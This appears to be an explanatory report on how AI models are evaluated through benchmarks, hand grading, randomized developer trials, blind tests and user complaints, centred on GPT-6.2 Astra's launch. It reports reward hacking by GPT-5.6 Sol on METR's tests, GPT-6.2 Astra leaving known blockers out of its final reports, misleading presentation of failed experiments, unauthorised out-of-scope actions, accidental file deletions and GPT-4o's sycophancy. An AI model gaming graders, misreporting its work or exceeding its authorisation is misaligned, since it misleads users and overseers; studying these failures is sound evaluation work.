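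These acceptance rates are out of date, because the newest model in the March study, Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025. The closest figure for newer models is the top score of 45.5% on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, which also grades whether a change is fit to merge, though its changes are much larger than those in METR's sample.

Outside programming, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each system's work with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best system scored 2.5% when the index first came out. The newer models used a stronger harness, which may explain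 part of the rise.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but when Epoch gave them its own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how these two models and four others did on that work. Epoch graded it by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and none of the six models met that standard on any task.

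The study, published in November, continued one from October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round's 11 tasks, which covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

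*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work by the percentage of Epoch's criteria for an employee's work that it meets. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Astra's 65% doesn't mean that it could do 65% of the jobs or that using it would save 65% of the time, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones, and someone still has to find and fix everything else.

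One failure in the October round shows why a person needs to check the work. The earlier GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still made a chart too crowded to communicate much.

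The November models had similar weaknesses in research. According to Hong, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on that task, but not the level it expects of an employee.

The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had also averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained about 17 points on this work between versions, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch's index gave no reason to expect this difference. Fable 5.2 set a record there with 174 points (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but Astra was close behind.

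Reviews and benchmark scores can differ because an index mixes many abilities. Two models can reach the same total, one through mathematics and the other through programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Another reason is that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found the models weakest on open-ended work that called for judgement.

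The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks. If the November round had about 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points. Chance could then nearly account for the whole difference. Epoch also chose the tasks, set the standard and did the grading. Its judgement of a good chart depends partly on its house style, and a law firm or a game studio might rank the two models differently. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is more reliable, at least for Epoch's kind of work, because it doesn't depend on comparing two averages.

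A model's average score on a checklist can also be much higher than the share of tasks it finishes. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports an extreme case from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis that gives models long office projects with thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. A developer who publishes the average could report a record score for the same results that a reviewer who needs finished work would call a failure.

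### When a model exploits the grader

A model can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and its estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's cheating (METR, 2026).

These hours are a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and used its successes and failures to calculate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

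METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. It notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

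METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If METR discards the four attempts, the model has solved three of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours but leaves much less data.

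Something similar happened with Sol's real results. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate far above the length of the longest tasks in the set, where METR does not consider its measurements reliable.

None of the three rules measures ability fairly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding the attempt would be fair only if models cheated at random, and they may well cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise solve. METR called none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded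 that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions. The published report is unflattering to Sol, which makes METR's claim easier to believe.

METR could compare the three rules only because it looked for cheating. A benchmark that only runs the tests counts every cheat that passes them as a success, so it uses the most generous rule by default. Even METR's usual rule applies only to cheating that METR detects. Users can face the same problem outside a test. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra pursues what an AI grader would like at the expense of what its user wants.

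### The case for automatic graders

Human judgement can be inconsistent. The maintainers METR recruited rejected 32% of human-written fixes that their own projects had accepted, whereas a set of tests usually gives the same code the same result. Tests are also cheap to rerun for each new model, while METR had to find maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour to review work on 95 tasks.

A model's name also has no effect on its test results. METR had to hide who had written each change so that its reviewers would not judge AI code by reputation. Willison and everyone else OpenAI invited knew they were using a preview of GPT-5.

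In METR's sample, the tests rarely rejected good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's audit found faults far more often, but it covered only tasks that o3 could not solve consistently, and unfair tests can put a task in that group.

Defenders of automatic grading can also argue that a test can include any quality someone can specify. OpenAI tested whether its models went beyond the target they were authorised to work on, which is one kind of unrequested action. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Speed is also easy to include. OpenAI reported that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

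The user's time is harder to measure, because a person has to be part of the test. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, although the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer method. Researchers randomly assigned people to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so the 1.8-fold speed-up may not apply to other work. But the method measures both the program's running time, which is an objective result, and the user's time, which SWE-bench Verified leaves out.

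Readability is harder still to specify. A rule against changing too many lines would catch the 300 reformatted lines in the SymPy example, but it would also penalise a repair that needed to be long. A developer could also train its next model to satisfy the rule without making the model's code easier to read. Another model could grade readability from written instructions, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so the grader might approve faults it would also produce. People also want different things from an answer, as the beginner and the advanced developer in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment did, so one definition of readable code would not suit both.

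## When first impressions are wrong and when they catch what tests miss

Programmers can recognise readable code without being able to define it, but they can be badly wrong about whether an AI tool has saved them time. The best-known evidence is an experiment METR ran in early 2025.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. Across 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

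They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers recorded their own times, so they knew how long each job had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Suppose a job took 119 minutes with AI. By the trial's estimate, it would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but a programmer who thought AI had saved 20% would have to believe it would have taken 149. Programmers can't check such a belief from experience because they do each job only once. The coin flips made it possible to compare similar groups of jobs.

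Screen recordings suggest why the slower work might have felt faster. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter, though the trial did not test this.

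The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and that they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial provides little evidence about what a programmer can do with Claude Fable 5.2. Its evidence about self-assessment is harder to dismiss, because even with a better model, people can't see how long a job would have taken without it.

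### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten people from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

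METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. These numbers are self-reported, but programmers did hold back jobs, which removed the ones on which AI might have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

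*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives the overall speed-up as 6% and notes that the programmers reported much larger speed-ups. The true figure could be well above 6% and still be lower than they reported.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be right, because someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but nobody would have bothered to build that dashboard without AI.

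Seven people in the survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or merely more cautious.

### Blind comparisons of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

People who know which model they are using may judge its reputation along with its answers. In a blind comparison, people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, paid for such a comparison after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025.

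Surge AI's 490 paid evaluators wrote prompts on personal matters, such as asking for sensitive advice or venting about a bad day. Each saw one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5's non-reasoning chat model, labeled A and B in random order. Over 850 conversations, they preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with 9% ties. The margin of error on the five-point gap is about six points, so the gap could be due to chance, although Surge AI called it a clear preference.

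An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could take a blind test. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence, since people may be more likely to post a result that surprises them. The site told both models to write short answers without formatting, because their usual styles made them too easy to recognise. This made the blind test fairer, but it removed some of the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

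Public opinion was far more lopsided than the results of either test. The day before the launch, Recall's *Predicted Model Performance* (2025) recorded forecasts from 105,551 users, who expected GPT-5 to win 73.1% of its contests with 50 other models. Within hours of the launch, forums were full of complaints that GPT-5 was cold and robotic. Recall's forecasts covered skills such as programming as well as conversation, so the blind tests can't disprove them. But the tests do suggest that most people who didn't know which model they were using would not have found GPT-5 obviously worse to talk to.

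The complaints could still be sincere and correct. A blind test of a few answers cannot reproduce months of daily conversation with GPT-4o, or the annoyance of losing it without warning. An even split in a blind test can also result from strong opposite preferences. VentureBeat found that many technical users liked GPT-5's directness, while people who wanted emotional support or help with creative work often preferred GPT-4o. If half of the users strongly prefer each model, withdrawing either one makes half of them unhappy.

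### Expectation, novelty, flattery and practice

People can hold on to their expectations despite a lot of contrary experience. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards estimated that it had saved 20%, although they had lost time. High expectations can also make a modest improvement feel like a failure, which may have happened to some GPT-5 users. Hiding the model's name removes expectations about that model, but not a general belief that AI saves time.

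A model's verbal habit can seem charming at first and tiresome later. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" could be charming, but over several models the habit became hard to miss. A reviewer who has a model for a few days may see only one such metaphor and not recognize it as a habit.

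Flattery can raise a rating without improving the advice. One of Surge AI's evaluators asked about having no success in dating. GPT-4o offered reassurance, including "you're worthy of love, just as you are", while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. That evaluator preferred GPT-5, but another wrote that GPT-4o was like a friend who understood their emotional state. Evaluators noted some sycophancy (flattering people or telling them what they want to hear) in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. They also praised GPT-4o's casual phrasing and emojis as more human. A fluent, friendly style can matter a great deal in a conversation about loneliness, but it is poor evidence that the advice is sound.

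Lack of practice can make a first impression too harsh. Only 44% of the programmers in METR's trial had previously used Cursor, the study's main AI tool. Domenic Denicola, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, explained that company policy ruled out most of the leading AI coding tools at work, so he could try them only on weekend projects. However, programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Longer practice might still help, but an early-access reviewer with two weeks may not get much beyond 50 hours.

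### The GPT-4o update that "felt" off

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results generally looked good in offline tests, which the company runs on fixed sets of prompts before a release. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and studying their ratings and usage, and those users seemed to like it.

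Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the older version on Monday.

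Users' ratings were a poor safeguard against sycophancy in GPT-4o because they had probably helped cause it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, and none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. In its first statement, part of which appears in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

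Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI agreed that this was the wrong call and promised to let such warnings block future launches, even when the test results looked good. But the warning was vague. The testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Cancelling every release that felt slightly off to someone might block many good ones, but a company could delay a release long enough to find out what the testers were noticing.

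### Faults that Claude's users noticed

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, describes the three faults the investigation found. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes prevented a model from choosing the most likely next token.

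The first of these faults initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. In a benchmark of 500 tasks with one request each, about four would go to the wrong servers. Even if the model failed all four, its score would fall by less than a percentage point. Anthropic also says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes them harder for tests to detect. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

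Users' reports were confusing too. After a routine change on 29 August, the share of requests sent to the wrong server grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. People in either group could describe their experience accurately without being able to estimate the overall error rate from it.

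In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic had changed the software around the models, not the models themselves. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning at every step once a session had been idle for more than an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar handicap in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness.

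Anthropic made a third change on 16 April, instructing the models to keep the text between their actions to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. The company later ran a broader set of tests, saw a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction.

Willison (2026) observed that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems". The users had described the symptoms well, but anyone who concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model itself was wrong about the cause.

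### Goblins, deleted files and a partly false alarm

People, rather than benchmarks, also caught ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

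The habit grew with later models, and OpenAI traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The original impression was vague, but it led to a pattern that OpenAI could count. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as common there as in other answers.

Some faults are serious enough that a few reports justify an investigation. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said the model had usually been trying to define a temporary folder and had deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computers without its usual protections. A user who lost files this way would notice, even if it happened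 in only one of 10,000 tasks and barely changed the model's benchmark score.

General complaints that a model has got worse are harder to confirm. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation of such complaints in October 2025. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find smaller problems, such as slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a loss of accuracy when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation.

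Users also complained that Codex was taking longer, although its response times had improved overall. In a few of the sessions they reported, the model had kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, so those users may have been right that their own work was taking longer. A more specific complaint, that Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence, led the team to a bug that had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

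AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in May 2026 Sottiaux's team fixed two issues that could explain complaints about GPT-5.5 in Codex.

### Which judgements to trust

One example, such as a Korean phrase in the middle of an English answer, is enough to show that a fault exists, without a control group. Users who remember how a model used to write can also notice a change in its manner, although they may not be able to say exactly what changed. The developer can then look for the cause and count how often the fault or change occurs.

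Reviewers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without the model to judge how much time it saved. To work out its error rate, they have to count its correct answers as well as the failures they remember, and find mistakes that looked right at the time.

Early-access reviewers are less likely than the public to find a rare fault because there are fewer of them. If a bug affects 0.25% of sessions, someone who tries 50 sessions has only about a 12% chance of encountering it. Among 100 people who each try 50 sessions, at least one will almost certainly see it. Readers therefore learn much more from a review that reports one strange answer than from a review that reports none.

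Developers are also more likely to publish a detailed account when a complaint leads them to a fault than when it doesn't, so these cases can't show what share of complaints are correct. Specific complaints are more useful to developers. Anthropic credited its Claude Code fixes to people who had used the feedback command or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

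## A conflict between scores and reviews: GPT-6.2 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, Theo Browne sent the company a letter with very specific complaints about the preview version. He made the letter public on launch day. Other early testers were nearly as harsh. But Astra's benchmark scores that day matched or fell just below those of the best model on the market.

### The launch scores

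OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the company's main claims, which were about professional work, science and cost. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional jobs, at 5% of the cost. It also reported that Astra scored 5.2 points more on that test than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, OpenAI reported a nine-point gain over GPT-6 Astra.

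The choice of Agents' Last Exam favored OpenAI. By OpenAI's figures, the older GPT-6 Astra was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on that benchmark, although Artificial Analysis put it eight points behind on its broader index. OpenAI also noted that Fable 5.2's result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of tasks.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar top scores in most of the launch charts. OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. The launch scores were therefore strong evidence that Astra was cheap for its ability, but weaker evidence that it was more able than its rivals.

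### What outsiders measured

On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored 62 and Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its maximum effort setting. The average task cost about $4 with Astra and $26.54 with Fable 5.2, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Mowshowitz pointed out that Fable 5.2 also scored 62 at "xhigh", one effort level down. The two models roughly tied on Epoch AI's index as well.

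The two models have the same list price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so most of the difference in cost probably comes from Astra using fewer tokens. But it doesn't always use fewer than the old Astra. Willison had both versions draw his pelican once at each setting. The new one was cheaper at "high" and "xhigh", but at "max" it cost 89 cents, compared with 63 cents for the old one. Since the new model's token prices are lower, it used roughly 75% more tokens at that setting.

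Some of the outside scores were excellent. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, 3D scene building and an early version of a robotics test, where it scored 79 to Fable 5.2's 75. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), another Chinese report, describes Astra as the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. On the benchmark's 25 public games, it needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% in one of the two harnesses, so scores could hardly rise any further.

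In programming, however, Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, and Sol lost three points. Both ran at maximum effort in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so unsuitable software is unlikely to explain the results. OpenAI reported that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

Artificial Analysis also found that when GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the answer to a factual question, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. The rate for GPT-6 Astra in September was 51%, so it had worsened unless the test changed in between. A programmer who read only these results would have expected a cheaper model that was no better at programming and somewhat more likely to make things up. Most of the loudest early testers were programmers or wrote for them.

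### Browne's letter

In Browne's most quoted example, he told Astra to make a new level for Outer Wilds, a video game about exploring a small solar system. Two hours later, according to the part of the letter that Willison reproduced, the model stopped and reported that it was blocked by an absurd question: "does r24's reviewer write it's clips to 24_g521.mp4 or 24_p11.mp4?"

The names in that question seem to come from how Astra organizes its own work. On long jobs it gives parts of the work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model with narrower instructions, and Browne thought it managed them pretty well. One subagent was apparently a reviewer that saved video clips. Browne had not chosen the file names and could not have known the answer, which did not affect the game.

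Browne's most serious example is ts-rust, a compiler project he had built to test AI models. It rewrites TypeScript, a programming language widely used for websites, in another language, Rust. 新智元 reports that he had already spent more than $300,000 worth of tokens on it. He wrote that after seven days of work by Astra, the compiler was 56% slower.

Browne also complained that he needed another model to interpret Astra's explanations of what it had done. This makes a long job much harder to supervise, because users can't correct a plan they don't understand.

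The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others. Browne quoted the blocking question word for word, so there is little doubt that the fault occurred, but it was in one run. The 56% is his own figure for one project. No other model spent seven days on the same code, so the figure can't show that Fable 5.2 or the older Astra would have done better. The complaint about explanations describes repeated experience, but without a count.

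Browne's letter also praised Astra. In 新智元's summary, he called it an excellent reviewer that found problems other models missed, and world-class at 3D work and games. He was impressed by how well it operated a computer, thought the quality of its code had clearly improved, and said it occasionally came up with brilliant new solutions. Artificial Analysis' 3D ranking supports his view of its 3D work, and OpenAI had also advertised cleaner code. His assessment therefore matched the benchmark results on much of what Astra could do, but he called it OpenAI's worst model release ever because of what it was like to work with.

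### Other early testers

Matt Shumer, an experienced tester, published his verdict eight minutes after the release. According to 极客公园, he called Astra basically unusable and did not recommend it. His remarks, as relayed in the Chinese reports, include no examples, so readers can't tell what went wrong, how often, or on what kind of work.

Ethan Mollick, who is usually patient with new models, found Astra very erratic and odd. He also called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without a noticeable improvement. This second criticism is stronger, and it conflicts with Astra's five-point gain on the Artificial Analysis index. It fits the flat programming score much better, as well as Epoch AI's hand-graded study, in which the new Astra did no better than the old one.

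The loops, unfinished assignments and confusing summaries that Keverenge reported were recurring frustrations among early testers. Testers also praised Astra, as Browne did, for spotting problems that other models missed and for its unconventional solutions. These accounts don't include the number of testers who praised or criticized the model, so the share who disliked it is unknown.

新智元 also reported, citing several unnamed sources, that OpenAI's engineers had switched from Astra to a very fast version of Sol for their daily work. OpenAI openly said that many of its employees used Sol as their default model. This is weak evidence against Astra, because a programmer could sensibly prefer a model that scores half a point less at a fifth of the cost for everyday jobs, even if Astra does well on hard ones.

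Some OpenAI employees were as extreme in the other direction. Noam Brown, a researcher there, wrote that for $20 a month people could now use a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown and Shumer could both have been right, because a model may solve a physics problem that most physicists can't and still be very frustrating to program with for a week.

### OpenAI's reply

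Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI answered the critics on X. He believed that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the last three to four days before launch. He also accepted that Astra's creative taste and ease of use still needed work.

The timing makes his explanation plausible for some of the reviews. The seven days of work on a compiler ended before the launch, so at least the first three days came before the changes. Shumer can hardly have formed his opinion in the eight minutes after the release, so he was judging an older version unless he had gone back to the model in the last days of the preview.

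However, Sottiaux did not say what had changed, at least in the part of his reply that Keverenge reports. Substantial changes might have fixed the loops, or they might have concerned only safety or speed. OpenAI could have settled much of this by running the Outer Wilds request several times on both versions and publishing the results.

Sam Altman's launch message is the best reason to doubt that the final changes solved the problem. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman announced that Astra and Sol were out and called them very smart, but said OpenAI had more to do to make them "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in its next releases. He was describing the models as launched, and as OpenAI's chief executive he had little reason to admit a weakness that his staff had just removed.

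### The causes of the disagreement

The complaints conflict with the scores for different reasons, and a late change of version is only one of them:

| Complaint | Evidence | Most likely reason the scores missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped to ask an unanswerable question | One run, with the question quoted | Task: a very open request, with a user available to ask |
| Left a compiler 56% slower | One project and Browne's own figure | Task: far longer than most benchmark jobs. An older version may have contributed |
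| Wrote explanations that were hard to follow | Several testers, no count | Grading: most tests do not score the explanation |
| Gave up too soon | Several testers, no count | Grading in part, if the final report hid what was missing |
| Was basically unusable | Shumer's overall verdict | Impossible to tell without an example |
| Brought no noticeable improvement | Mollick's overall verdict | No real conflict in programming, where the score was flat |

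The request for an Outer Wilds level left almost everything to the model. A benchmark task usually comes with a clear goal and nobody to consult, so the model has to decide details such as file names itself. Willison's own trial shows how much the request can matter. He asked Astra, working in the Codex desktop app, to make a video that played two animations one above the other, and gave it their addresses, the wording of the labels, and the video's length and size in pixels. Astra made the video, then lengthened it from ten seconds to 20 when he asked.

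Willison's task was much easier than creating a new game level, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two prompts. But it suggests that the trouble came from Browne leaving Astra to make the decisions that required knowing what the user wanted. Willison had already made nearly all of those decisions himself.

The compiler probably ended up slower because the job was so long. On a long job, a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, and a bad decision on the second day can spoil the next five days of work. Few benchmarks run long enough to reveal this. A difference in grading can't explain the slower compiler, because any benchmark that timed it before and after would have recorded the same failure.

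Reviewer error is hardest to rule out in the overall verdicts. Browne called Astra the worst release in OpenAI's history, which meant comparing a fresh annoyance with memories of many older models, and he had changed his mind about GPT-5 soon after its launch. His reports of the blocked run, the file-name question and the unreadable explanations rely much less on memory, because they describe what he saw directly.

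Benchmark costs also leave out the user's time. OpenAI counted the tokens that Astra saved, but Keverenge observed that saving tokens does not necessarily save time. In Browne's test, the important loss was the two hours he spent waiting for a question he couldn't answer.

### Obstacles left out of the final report

OpenAI's own tests support one group of complaints. The GPT-6.2 system card includes a test for what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". A blocker is anything that prevents a model from finishing a job as asked, such as a missing file or a broken tool. The test measures whether a model that knows about a blocker tells the user in its final response. GPT-6.2 Astra left out a known blocker in 22.28% of coding tasks, about twice GPT-6 Astra's rate of 11.09%.

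Suppose a user asks for a program that charts a company's sales, but the model has no password for the sales database. It could reasonably fill the chart with invented figures temporarily, as long as it says so at the end. If it reports only that the chart is ready, the user may show the invented figures to a client.

At these rates, someone who gave GPT-6.2 Astra ten tasks like those in the test would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one report that left out an obstacle, compared with 69% for GPT-6 Astra. A tester could therefore easily discover the fault in a week but would struggle to tell that its rate had doubled. Detecting the increase took a test with many tasks and the same rules for both models.

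The word "deception" suggests a motive that the percentage can't establish. A model might leave out an obstacle because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful, or because it is bad at judging what a reader needs to know. Browne's difficulty with Astra's explanations makes the second reason believable, but both could apply, and either would leave the user misinformed.

The result is most relevant to the complaint that Astra gave up too soon. Stopping early wastes some time if the model explains why it stopped, but may cause damage before anyone notices if the model reports success. The test is also somewhat relevant to the confusing summaries, though a report that mentions the obstacle in impenetrable jargon would presumably pass, even if the reader might not understand it.

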